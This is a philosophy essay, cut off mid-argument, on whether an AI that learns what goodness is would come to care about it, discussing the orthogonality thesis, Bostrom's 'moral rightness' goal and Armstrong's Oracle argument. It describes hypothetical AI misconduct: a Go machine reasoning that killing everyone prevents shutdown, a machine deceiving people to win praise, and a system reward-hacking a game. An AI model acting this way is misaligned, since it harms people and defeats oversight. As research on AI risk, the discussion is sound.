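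The prisoners and patients in these studies judged familiar acts, such as hitting people and stealing, which they had learned as children to call wrong. None of them had accepted a definition of good, whereas the machine has worked out that goodness is some property F, which it may never have had any reason to care about.

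## How a desire for the good becomes a desire for F

Suppose a woman wants to meet whoever wrote an anonymous novel, and then learns that her neighbour wrote it. She will now want to meet her neighbour. Her husband, who has no interest in the writer, learns the same fact and gains no new desire.

Learning that "good = F" could make an agent want F if it already has a desire for the good as such, which is a desire to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. The agent may be indifferent to F before it learns the definition, but afterwards it wants F because it knows that F is what it was looking for. An agent with no desire for the good as such can learn the same definition without gaining a new desire.

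The new desire for F is derived, like the paperclip machine's desire for wire, but wire is a means of making paperclips, whereas producing F is producing goodness. Both desires still depend on a belief, and the agent would stop wanting F if it stopped believing that good is F. This is consistent with the Humean theory of motivation, because the agent's reasoning starts from a desire it already had.

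### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses whichever act has the highest expected utility, where

utility = w × (units of good) + (1 − w) × (paperclips).

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the good as such compared with paperclips. The agent can choose one of three acts. Act A yields 10 units of F. Act B yields 8 units of H, another property that might turn out to be goodness. Act C yields 6 paperclips. At first the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to "good = F" and 0.7 to "good = H". We assume that if goodness is F, one unit of F counts as one unit of good, and likewise for H.

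Before the agent learns which definition is true, it expects 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of good from A and 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 from B. Once it learns that good is F, it expects 10 units from A and none from B. The table gives the expected utility of each act for four values of w.

| w | Before learning: A, B, C | Choice | After learning: A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 6 | C | 0, 0, 6 | C |
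| 0.2 | 0.6, 1.12, 4.8 | C | 2, 0, 4.8 | C |
| 0.45 | 1.35, 2.52, 3.3 | C | 4.5, 0, 3.3 | A |
| 1 | 3, 5.6, 0 | B | 10, 0, 0 | A |

With w = 1, the agent switches from B to A. Only its belief about which act serves its goal has changed. With w = 0, the agent also knows that A would yield ten units of good, but it gives them no weight and goes on making paperclips. A strong internalist would deny that this agent has really judged F to be good, but it makes paperclips under either description.

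With w = 0.2, learning the definition gives the agent a stronger motive to produce F, because a unit of F is now worth 0.2 to it instead of 0.06. But a paperclip is worth 0.8, so it still chooses C. It would choose A only if 10w were greater than 6(1 − w), that is, if w were greater than 0.375. This threshold depends on the acts available. Even with w = 0.2, the agent would give up the six paperclips for more than 24 units of F.

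The agent with w = 0.45 makes paperclips until it learns the definition and then starts to produce F. It cared about the good all along, but it had been too unsure what goodness was to give up any paperclips for it. An observer might therefore mistakenly think that moral knowledge had given it a new goal. The same thing happens for any w between 0.375 and about 0.517, above which the agent would have chosen B at the start.

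By contrast, an agent that simply wants F, whether or not F is good, chooses A from the beginning, and learning the definition makes no difference to it. If it later found out that good was H after all, it would still choose A. Discoveries about goodness change what an agent does only if it wants the good as such, or something closely connected with it.

People don't always make the step from "good" to F, though the calculation makes it look automatic. A man might sincerely want to do good, accept an argument that goodness is pleasure, and still feel no desire to give strangers pleasure. An artificial agent could fail in the same way if it doesn't reliably combine its beliefs with its desires.

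### Smith's fetishism argument

Michael Smith thinks something would be wrong with a person motivated like the agent with w = 1. In *The Moral Problem*, he starts from the observation that when good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motives change too. Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, retells Smith's example of someone who plans to vote for the libertarians until a friend convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is good and strong-willed, he will then want to vote for them.

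Internalists can say that his new judgement brings the new motive with it. Externalists have to explain the motive by a separate desire, which he had before the conversation and which now leads him to favour the other party. Smith thought this could only be a desire to do what is right as such. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* desire and contrast it with a *de re* desire for the particular things that are right, such as helping a friend.

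But Smith argued that good people care directly about their friends, honesty and justice. Being moved only by the thought of doing right is, in his words, "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". He drew on Bernard Williams's example of a man who has a chance to save his wife. If the man needs the thought that saving her is right, he has "one thought too many". Smith concluded that externalists give a false picture of good people.

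Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in 1999 that externalists don't have to say a good person has only one basic desire. As Bosco (2025) explains in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, Svavarsdóttir thinks the desire to be moral is one part of a good person's motivation, alongside motives such as kindness and loyalty. A concern derived from this desire can also become independent of it. Someone may first take an interest in a cause because she thinks she ought to, and later care about it without thinking about morality.

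Zhang answers that having other concerns does not remove the fault. A man with an erotic attachment to his shoes is a shoe fetishist even if he also cares about other things. On this view, which Zhang takes from R. Jay Wallace, a fetish is an interest in something that doesn't deserve it, and rightness doesn't deserve it. When a kind person helps a stranger, her reason for helping, perhaps that the stranger is in pain, is also what makes the act right. An act's rightness cannot be what makes it right, so rightness cannot be her reason.

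This answer is less convincing if good = F, because it assumes that rightness is something other than the features that make acts right. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, points out that if being right just consists in, say, maximising happiness, that property may itself be what makes acts right. Similarly, if goodness is F, an agent that wants goodness wants the property that makes things good. Zhang could still object to the description under which the agent wants it, much as the neighbour might wish her visitor had not come only to meet a novelist.

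### Explaining moral motivation without a desire for the good as such

Strandberg also argues that externalists seldom need to appeal to a desire to do what is right as such. Suppose a woman thinks acts are right if they help people in need, and she wants to help people in need. She gives nothing to beggars because she thinks they will spend the money on drugs. When she finds out that they won't, she comes to think that giving is right and is motivated to give. Her desire to help people in need explains the change, so she doesn't also have to want to do what is right as such.

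Changes in motive are harder to explain when people revise their view of what makes acts right. Even then, people often already have a desire that can explain the change. An egoist who comes to accept a more altruistic morality has probably always had some inclination to help others. Strandberg allows that a desire to do what is right as such may be needed when someone adopts a new standard and has never wanted what it recommends. The paperclip machine is in this position when it learns that good = F, so the particular concerns that can explain why people's motives change give us no reason to expect its motives to change.

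James Dreier suggested that a good person might have a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. Zhang (2021) illustrates this in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* with Dreier's example of David, who comes to believe that it is right to stop using chimpanzees in medical research. David wants to want to do what is right, and this produces a desire to stop using chimpanzees. The new desire then continues on its own and is not conditional on stopping being right, so Dreier thinks David is not a fetishist.

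Zhang accepts that this may avoid the charge of fetishism but argues that it turns externalism into a form of conditional internalism. A person who wants to treat her friends well, keep her promises and avoid hurting anyone has more unified desires if she also wants to want whatever is right. If rationality requires unified desires, every rational person would have this second-order desire and would be motivated by her moral judgements. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord had already questioned whether more general desires make anyone more rational, since someone who likes coffee ice cream doesn't become more rational by acquiring a desire for ice cream in general. Zhang replies that a general desire can explain a particular one and make it seem less arbitrary.

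Even if Zhang is right about people, the argument gives the paperclip machine no new motive. The woman's second-order desire unifies moral desires that she already has. The machine has no moral desires to unify, and its one final goal already unifies the desires it does have.

Richard Yetter Chappell largely agrees with Smith about what good people want. In *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, he argues that the proper objects of desire are good things, not goodness. Someone who cares about other people only because he wants whatever is desirable treats them almost as means to a broader aim. Chappell thinks goodness indicates which things to care about and is not usually one more thing to care about. His account doesn't explain how an agent that doesn't care about those things would come to care about them.

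Chappell makes an exception for moral uncertainty. Suppose you know everything about the psychology of chickens, but don't know whether their minds are sufficiently connected over time for a painless death to harm them. You might reasonably want not to kill them if the connections they have matter. This desire is abstract, but you can't replace it with a more concrete one until you know which connections matter. The agent in the example is similarly uncertain whether goodness is F or H.

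### Whether it would be a fault in a machine

Smith's argument is about what good people are like, and it would not show that a machine with w = 1 is impossible or badly designed. Something seems wrong with the man who saves his wife because it is right, partly because she can expect him to love her. Patients don't normally expect love from a machine that allocates hospital beds, and they may be satisfied if it allocates the beds well.

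A desire for the good as such can also be useful to an agent that is still learning. Bosco imagines Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy vegetables are healthy for most people, but doctors advise patients who take the blood thinner warfarin not to eat them. To avoid being a fetishist about health in Smith's sense, Haley would need a basic desire as specific as wanting, when she isn't taking warfarin, to eat food high in vitamin K. It seems more sensible for her just to want healthy food.

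Dreier's second-order desire might be worse than a desire for the good as such in a machine that makes mistakes. Suppose a machine believes that good = H and acquires a lasting desire for H. It then learns that good = F and acquires an equally strong desire for F. Unless something removes the old desire, the machine will want both. If it has to choose between 10 units of F and 11 units of H, it will choose H, even though it knows that good is not H. The condition "so long as it is right", which seems cold in David's case, would prevent this.

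However, direct concern for particular things can protect people from their own theories. A kind man who becomes convinced that some group's suffering doesn't matter may still be unable to hurt them. An agent with w = 1 has no such protection. Before it learned the definition, it would have chosen B and produced no good, and if H had been something cruel, no sympathy would have held it back. Jonas Olson suggested that in people a desire to do what is right could be a "safety device" for occasions when more direct concerns fail. For a machine, we could try the opposite and add some direct concern for human life and honesty to its desire for the good as such. The machine would then sometimes go against a correct definition, but it would be less dangerous when its definition was wrong.

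### Bostrom's proposal to aim at whatever is right

In *Choosing the criteria for choosing* (2014), a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what final goal designers should give a superintelligence if they could give it any goal. He thinks it would be reckless to choose an ethical theory and build it in. No theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even a simple theory leaves difficult questions unanswered. If only pleasure is good, for instance, we would still need to know whether two exact copies of the same brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one.

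One alternative Bostrom considers, which he calls "moral rightness", is to give the machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and rely on its superior intelligence to find out what that is. In the worked example, the designers would set w to 1 and leave the machine to work out the probabilities. The proposal concerns right acts rather than good things, but it relies on the same step from a general desire to a particular one. The designers supply the motive, and moral knowledge only determines what the machine is motivated to do in particular.

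Bostrom suggests that the machine might acquire the idea of rightness as part of a general ability to understand language. It could then look for acts that fit the idea while improving its understanding of it. The designers would not have to settle whether the machine fully grasped the concept in an internalist's sense, because a machine that wanted to do whatever the word "right" correctly applies to would do the same things either way. They would still have to give it the correct goal, and Bostrom warns that a mistaken account of "morally right" could lead to outcomes that are morally very wrong. For example, a machine that learned to aim at whatever people praise might find it easier to deceive people than to do what is right.

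He compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, on which a machine would do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, so far as our wishes would agree. A machine that aimed at moral rightness would not need rules about whose wishes to include or how much agreement to require. It would also do the right thing even if our improved wishes were odious. In *Superintelligence 24* (2015), Katja Grace doubts that we need to decide about morality first, because if people care about objective morality, a machine that followed their improved wishes would come to care about it too.

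If there are no moral truths, a machine whose only goal is to do what is right may have nothing to pursue. Bostrom suggests telling it to follow our extrapolated wishes instead, or to shut down, if it thinks it sufficiently probable that there are no moral truths. In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) objects to the assumption that ethics has a final answer for a machine to find. She thinks that ethics is always a work in progress, and that people who left it to a machine might lose the ability to ask how they should live. Part of this objection remains even if "good = F" is true and final, because people could still forget how to think about ethics for themselves.

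The proposal might also be terrible for us even if it worked as intended. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace us with what Bostrom calls "hedonium", matter organised to produce pleasure efficiently. He considers letting the machine follow humanity's extrapolated wishes instead, so long as it does nothing morally impermissible. But this would not protect us if only the morally best act is permissible.

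Bostrom would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the machine convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure. He admits that this preference does not give morality absolute priority, but he thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He argues that the other galaxies are the same either way, so we should compare only what happens in the Milky Way. There we might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones, which he considers far more immoral than anything people have done so far. He nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way.

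Making w less than 1 would not be enough to produce Bostrom's compromise. If we replaced paperclips in the formula with human lives, the machine would compare the value of a galaxy full of hedonium with the value of a galaxy full of people. The result would be the same for every similar galaxy, so the machine would fill them all with hedonium or all with people. To get the compromise, the designers would have to make the first galaxy for people count for much more than the second. They would have to decide this themselves, because a machine that aimed only at what is right would have no reason to keep a galaxy for us unless morality required it.

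## Whether intelligence or rationality would supply the motive

Designers who followed Bostrom's proposal would build in a desire to do whatever is right, and the machine would only have to find out what that is. Nobody gave the paperclip machine such a desire. If it comes to want F, that desire must come from something else about it, perhaps its intelligence, its rationality, or simply the fact that it is an agent.

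### What the orthogonality thesis requires

Applied to F, the orthogonality thesis requires only that, at every level of intelligence, there could be an agent whose conduct F does not govern. The agent might never judge F to be good, might judge it good without being moved, or might be moved too weakly, like the agent in the worked example that cared a little about the good and still made paperclips. Refuting the thesis on this point would require showing that, above some level of intelligence, no agent of any of these kinds is possible.

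The thesis doesn't depend on externalism. Even if every agent that judged F to be good had some motive to pursue it, a very intelligent agent might never make that judgement, or might want something else more.

Bostrom's thesis is stronger than this, because it covers almost every final goal. It would be false if counting sand were the only final goal that highly intelligent agents without a wish for F could have. If intelligence always brought even a faint wish for F, some combinations of intelligence and goals would also be impossible, because no intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. But such a faint wish would do little to protect us, since a machine that was only slightly reluctant to melt down our cars would still do it.

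### Bostrom's defence

If beliefs about what is good cannot motivate by themselves, as the Humean theory holds, that would support the thesis. Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could be true even if they can. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do. An agent might also reach any level of intelligence without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or somebody might build a system that pursues a goal effectively but is so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

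Of Bostrom's three suggestions, only the one about overriding desires helps to explain how a machine could accept "good = F" and keep pursuing its old goal. The other two are about machines that never accept this definition. So the thesis could be true even if our machine gave up paperclips as soon as it understood the definition, as long as some equally intelligent machine never accepted it.

Bostrom also considers the least favourable case for the thesis, that there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. He replies that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack some other faculty that full comprehension requires. He compares such an agent to a man in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache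 on Wednesday, although he knows that he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

Bostrom describes conditions that would be enough to save the thesis, without proving that any of them hold. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so an opponent has to rule out all of the agents he describes.

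### Whether predicting people requires moral knowledge

In *The domain of orthogonality*, an essay on an internet forum, Catherall replies that a gap in an agent's rationality makes it worse at some goals than at others. Suppose the man who ignores future Tuesdays wants to suffer as little as possible over his whole life. Each week he must take either one unit of pain on Wednesday or ten on Tuesday. Even if he is brilliant at chess, he will choose Tuesday every time, and after a year he will have suffered 520 units instead of 52.

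Catherall thinks that a gap in moral understanding would similarly make a machine bad at any goal that requires it to predict people. If moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, this would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals. For example, people would try very hard to stop a machine from turning the world into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict what they would do. To do this well, it would have to understand the morality that guides them, and that understanding would then motivate it to change its plans.

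Catherall admits some exceptions. The machine wouldn't need to predict people if its project were too small or remote for them to notice, or if it were so powerful that nothing they did mattered. It might also pick up moral truths only implicitly, in a way that didn't motivate it.

A more serious difficulty is that people act on what they believe is right, and they may be mistaken. To predict an astrologer's advice, we need to know what astrologers believe about the planets, but not whether those beliefs are true. Catherall suggests that human behaviour gave rise to the idea of moral facts. That may be so, but a machine could still study the behaviour and the beliefs behind it. Even if it knew the truth about goodness, it could make its predictions with the substitute concept G, which applies to exactly the things that are good but doesn't attract the machine to them. Catherall's argument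 would succeed if an agent had to be drawn to good things to predict people who are. The thesis would then fail for many of the goals that worry people most.

### Smith's practicality requirement

Some philosophers expect the motive to come from rationality instead of intelligence. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that people and AI systems will share moral values. Any rational agent, biological or digital, might recognise the moral law as binding, and its agreement with us would be voluntary. But the paper also notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which is why we can blame them. If an agent can break a law it recognises, recognising the law doesn't guarantee that it will obey.

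Michael Smith's practicality requirement states that if someone judges an act to be right, either she is motivated to do it or she is practically irrational. This allows for a mother with postnatal depression who judges that she ought to feed her baby but has no motive to do so. Smith would call her practically irrational, and would say the same of a machine that judged it right to produce F but had no motive to do so.

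Smith bases this on a requirement of coherence between desires and beliefs about what is desirable. A man who believes that learning the piano is desirable but has no desire to learn it is incoherent, and he can fix this by acquiring the desire or giving up the belief. Smith compares this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a desire is correct if its object is desirable, much as a belief is correct if it is true. On this view, evidence that a thing is desirable supports wanting it. A machine that learned that F was good but did not come to want F would be like someone who saw pouring rain but did not come to believe that it was raining.

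A highly capable machine could probably be irrational in this way, because the incoherence would not reduce the number of paperclips it makes. If it believed that wire was both cheap and expensive, it would make bad purchases, and a more intelligent machine would be better at noticing and correcting the mistake. Not wanting F doesn't lead to bad purchases. The machine prefers the outcome with more paperclips, so its preferences are consistent with one another and nobody can exploit them. If it came to want F, it would make fewer paperclips, because it would spend some of its resources on F.

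Smith's recent account of self-control shows what might correct such a fault. He imagines a man who sometimes finds that he most wants to do something other than what he believes he has most reason to do. When this happens, he pinches himself, and the pain brings his desires into line. He may do this because he wants to be rational and believes that pinching helps, or it may be a reflex set off by his belief that he is being irrational. Smith thinks we would have to find out by observation which mechanisms people have. Engineers could build either mechanism into a machine, but they could also leave out both and still have a machine that could run a factory.

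Whether the practicality requirement applies to the machine depends on what "practically rational" includes. If it means only skill at reaching goals, the machine is practically rational but isn't motivated by its judgment of what is good, so the requirement is false. If it includes wanting what one judges to be good, the requirement may be true, but a machine can be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense without being practically rational. Perhaps the general process that keeps a mind's beliefs coherent would also bring its desires into line with them, but the practicality requirement doesn't establish this claim about how minds work.

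### Whether being an agent brings moral commitments

Constitutivists try to derive reasons for action from what makes something an agent. They often compare agency to a game like chess, whose rules bind anyone who plays it. Someone who insists on moving a rook diagonally is not playing chess. If acting had rules like this, and if some of them were moral, no agent could escape morality by having unusual desires.

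Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, and that a duty to respect other people as ends in themselves follows from this. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Armstrong reports in *General Purpose Intelligence* that one researcher has proposed Gewirth's view as a starting point for studying machine morality.

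Smith hopes a more recent version will replace his failed argument that rational desires converge. He starts from the idea that some kinds of things have a built-in standard of success. For instance, a good parasite is good at living off its host. Smith thinks agents also have such a standard, and that an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do and would still do so in somewhat different circumstances.

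Followers of Hume can say that an ideal agent's reasons depend on the desires it happens to have, once these are coherent. Smith objects that such an agent's success would be fragile. A young man who wants to spend everything now may prevent his older self from getting what he wants then, and other people may get in his way at any age. Smith proposes that an ideal agent also has desires to help and not to interfere. It wants everyone to have the abilities they need to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and it wants not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities. Success is more secure when all agents have these two desires. Smith concludes that any agent without them is open to criticism, whatever else it wants, though he defers the argument that no other account of an ideal agent is better.

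The paperclip machine seems to have little use for these desires. It has one permanent goal, so its earlier and later selves want the same thing. People might get in its way, but it would be protected by their desire not to interfere with it, rather than by any such desire of its own. Smith allows that an agent could also succeed by dominating everyone else. He considers this fragile, because the others might be stronger in slightly different circumstances, but it might not be fragile for a machine far more powerful than we are.

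Even if Smith is right about ideal agents, the machine doesn't have to be one. He counts sharks, and perhaps some insects, as agents, because simple desires and beliefs explain what they do. The machine could be a far better planner than any shark and still lack the desires to help and not to interfere. Smith would say it still had a normative reason to help us. It would be like the corrupt Chancellor, who has a good reason for her tax but is not motivated by that reason.

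David Enoch replies to constitutivists that someone can ask why they should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which lacks whatever is supposed to be essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. We might tell the shmagent that it isn't acting unless it is committed to respecting people. It could answer that it is happy to do something very similar to acting, and ask for a reason to act instead.

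Several philosophers think this objection is weaker than it looks. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's rules comes from, and notes that some constitutivists think these rules have authority because we can't escape being agents.

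These replies may succeed in defending the reasons, but a machine doesn't need a reason to be a shmagent. If agency includes a commitment to respect people, and the paperclip machine has no such commitment, then the machine is not an agent, but it could still melt down our cars. For constitutivism to supply a motive, we would need to show that a system without moral commitments couldn't plan, or at least couldn't plan well. This is hard to do on any one account of agency. If sharks are agents, the machine is surely one too, but then being an agent doesn't involve much morality. If agency is as demanding as Korsgaard thinks, it may involve a lot of morality, but then something could be very good at making paperclips without being an agent.

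### Reflecting on goals

People sometimes change their minds about what to live for, and perhaps a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous could too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which includes the ability to consider whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but not for general intelligence. They also think that only general intelligence would put a machine beyond our control, since a program that can only play chess is no threat, however well it plays.

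Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary. The machine has already had to look beyond the board to see that someone might switch it off, so they see no reason why it would stop before considering whether winning matters.

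Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything we can, but its greater intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Likewise, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping promises is better, other things being equal, is false, so an intelligent machine will reject it.

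This reply doesn't work for a machine that has accepted a true definition of good. Such a machine knows that "better" doesn't mean "leads to more paperclips", and it can conclude that many goals are better than its own because pursuing them would produce more F. Müller and Cannon seem to be right that the machine can have these thoughts, but having them might not lead it to adopt a better goal.

Häggström also argues that intelligence wouldn't give a machine a motive to change its goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs some way of comparing that goal with another, such as preserving ecosystems, before it can decide whether to switch. Because its goal is still to make paperclips, it picks whichever goal would lead to more of them, which is nearly always the one it has. He describes an exception in which an even more powerful machine captures it, threatens to destroy every paperclip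 it can find unless the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The captive would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

According to Häggström, a machine could not change its goals and then fail to act on the new ones, because a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a machine might sometimes reflect on its final goal but would seldom or never revise it, except in unusual cases like the capture.

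Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people revise their goals. They think that someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. This seems right, but a person who gave it up would probably be bored, miss his friends, or want to do something that other people valued. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when two goals conflict. The paperclip machine has only one final goal, so it has no competing desire that could give it a reason to change that goal.

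Dung suggests that people may not revise their truly final goals, if these are basic drives such as the drives for food and air. A hunger striker can refuse to eat but still feels hungry. Even if people do revise their final goals, Dung thinks machines may be different, because training may fix the final goals of many AI systems by a process that doesn't depend on how well they reason.

Häggström treats our flexibility as a sign that we are confused about what we want, and he thinks the machine has no such confusion. This is less persuasive, because he admits that people may not have final goals at all, and if we don't, there may be nothing for us to be confused about. His argument about comparing goals works only for an agent that already has a definite goal and judges every possible change by it. A machine with several vague aims might revise them as people do. Further training could also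 change a machine's goals without the machine choosing the change. Neither kind of change would necessarily lead to F.

Müller and Cannon briefly consider whether a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt it could, and also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But the paperclip machine is strongly motivated to make paperclips and lacks only a motive to do what is good.

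### Whether a machine learns to care as it learns to think

Peter Railton proposed in 2020 that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. If they do, he thought, "responsiveness to ethically relevant features" might be built deeply into machines that are good at thinking in general, and removing it might seriously damage their ability to solve problems. Part of his evidence was that psychopaths struggle with some kinds of thinking as well as with morality. Dung points out that Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral. If Railton is right, though, an immoral superintelligence might be very unlikely.

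Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. The orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, so more intelligent agents could still be better at moral reasoning.

Whether this answers Railton depends on what he means by "responsiveness". If a machine responds to someone's pain just by noticing it and taking it into account in its predictions, Dung is right that the machine needn't care. But Railton may mean that the machine treats the pain as something to prevent, and that it couldn't learn to think well without doing so. Dung accepts that the thesis would be threatened if an agent needed particular final goals to acquire certain abilities. He doesn't think Railton has shown that it does, and the difficulties of some psychopaths are weak evidence for this, especially as other psychopaths reason well.

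Dung finds some evidence against the view that intelligence would supply the motive in reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to get as much of a numerical reward as possible. Engineers can use almost any reward, and systems often become very good at collecting rewards that their designers specified badly. For instance, one system that was supposed to play a video game found that it could score by going round in circles, and became highly skilled at this pointless task. But a video game requires a narrow range of skills, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward. He also notes that the final goals of systems trained in other ways are harder to identify.

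Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they acquire human values and knowledge from the same text. He thinks intelligence requires such values. Any real situation involves far too many possible actions and consequences to examine them all, so an agent needs some way to pick out the relevant ones. Someone buying a chair, for example, quickly considers its price, safety and appearance without calculating the effects of every chair in the world.

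Heylighen uses "values" broadly, for any criteria that consistently lead someone to prefer some options to others. An agent probably needs criteria in this sense, but they needn't be moral ones. A paperclip machine could learn to attend to the price of wire and ignore the colour of the delivery van. Heylighen also holds that language models get their goals from their users and have none of their own. If so, a model might use everything it had absorbed about human values to help a user whose goals were terrible. He therefore thinks the real problem is making sure these models apply the ethical values they have learned.

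### Possibility and likelihood

Armstrong defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He makes exceptions much like Bostrom's. His first example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that gets as much reward as possible in whatever environment it meets. We can choose any reward for AIXI, so it can have almost any goal we can measure. Nobody could build it, because no computer could finish its computations. But Armstrong asks us to imagine having such an agent design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the thesis is false, there is some goal for which even this designer would fail, as would a human society that spent a million years on the problem.

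Another of Armstrong's arguments starts from a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, which he calls an Oracle. We could connect it to a system with ordinary human intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The system would ask the Oracle what would happen if it bought a certain mine, bribed a certain official or did nothing, and would then choose whichever option led to the most paperclips. The two together would behave like a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why we couldn't build an accurate Oracle, or why we couldn't use its answers this way.

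This argument is especially strong because it doesn't depend on any theory of moral judgement. The Oracle may know that good is F, and may even care about F, but its answers can still be used to make paperclips as long as they are accurate. An opponent could object that a superintelligence that cared about F would refuse to answer, or would lie to save us. They would then have to show that every possible Oracle would do this, including one built specifically to answer.

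Armstrong also argues against the idea that all the superintelligent machines people might build would end up with one of a few goals. He says many designers would try to prevent this because they would want their machines to keep the goals they had chosen. He cites someone else's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. But he admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. When he posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on an internet forum, he said it would succeed if it forced people to argue that intelligent machines would be moral instead of assuming it.

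Showing that such machines are possible doesn't show that they are likely. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often confuse three claims. The first is that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The second is that there is a substantial chance that intelligent machines will have harmful goals. The third is that we can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, so a machine is almost certain to have goals incompatible with ours. Bostrom and Armstrong argue mainly for the first claim, and that claim does little to support the other two.

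The word "orthogonal" may encourage the confusion, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll described in the essay, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what was theoretically possible, though an early comment may have influenced them. Both polls are too small to establish how common the mistake is.

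Engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random from all possible goals. If they did, the third claim would follow, since very few of those goals would suit us. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that if it isn't much harder to build machines with goals we can live with, most developers will build those, because they don't want to wipe out the world. Developers might also copy human brains or imitate evolution, and so produce machines with motives like ours. Or a machine might be unable to model social life without acquiring some real sense of responsibility, which is close to Railton's proposal. Bostrom, however, thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human values.

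In most of these cases, learning that F was good wouldn't by itself make a machine want F. The motive would come from its designers or from whatever they had copied. Dung adds that a superintelligence that ended up with harmful goals would usually keep them, however good its moral judgement was.

There may also be a middle case between a machine that can keep any goal and one that always becomes moral. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström describes how a machine's goal might change step by step as the machine revised it. The machine could end up with almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, and would always end up with the same one if every sufficiently intelligent agent has to obey an objective morality. But there might be a limited number of possible final goals, and the starting goal would determine which one the machine reached. Designers would then have less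 freedom than the thesis suggests, and they would have to find out which starting goals led to acceptable results.

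## Whether knowing what is good settles what to do

Suppose a machine has the motive that the paperclip machine lacks. It accepts that good is F, concludes that it ought to produce some F, and is always inclined to do what it thinks it ought to do. It may still have to decide what to do. Clarke-Doane argues that someone could know everything about what they ought to do and still face that decision. He calls this the new open question argument, after Moore's argument that describing a thing leaves open whether it is good.

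Clarke-Doane developed the argument in a 2020 book, *Morality and Mathematics*, which compares ethics with geometry. In Euclid's geometry, if a point is not on a given line, exactly one line through the point is parallel to that line. In hyperbolic geometry, there are many. Mathematicians can accept both geometries as true of different structures, and they don't have to choose between them unless they are asking about physical space. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, says that practical questions are different because we have to settle on one answer. For example, we can't both push a man off a footbridge and leave him where he is.

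### Good and good-twin

Suppose that F is saving as many lives as possible, and that the machine faces the footbridge dilemma, where it can save five people from a trolley only by pushing a man into the trolley's path. Pushing him is then good. Suppose also that the machine ought to push him.

Suppose people on a planet much like Earth use the words "good" and "ought" as we do, to give advice, criticise one another and decide what to do. But their words refer to different properties, which no act of deliberately killing someone can have. We can call these properties good-twin and ought-twin, after the "Moral Twin Earth" that Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described in the early 1990s. Pushing the man is good but not good-twin, and the machine ought to push him but ought-twin not to.

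The argument then runs as follows.

1. The machine knows that it ought to push the man.

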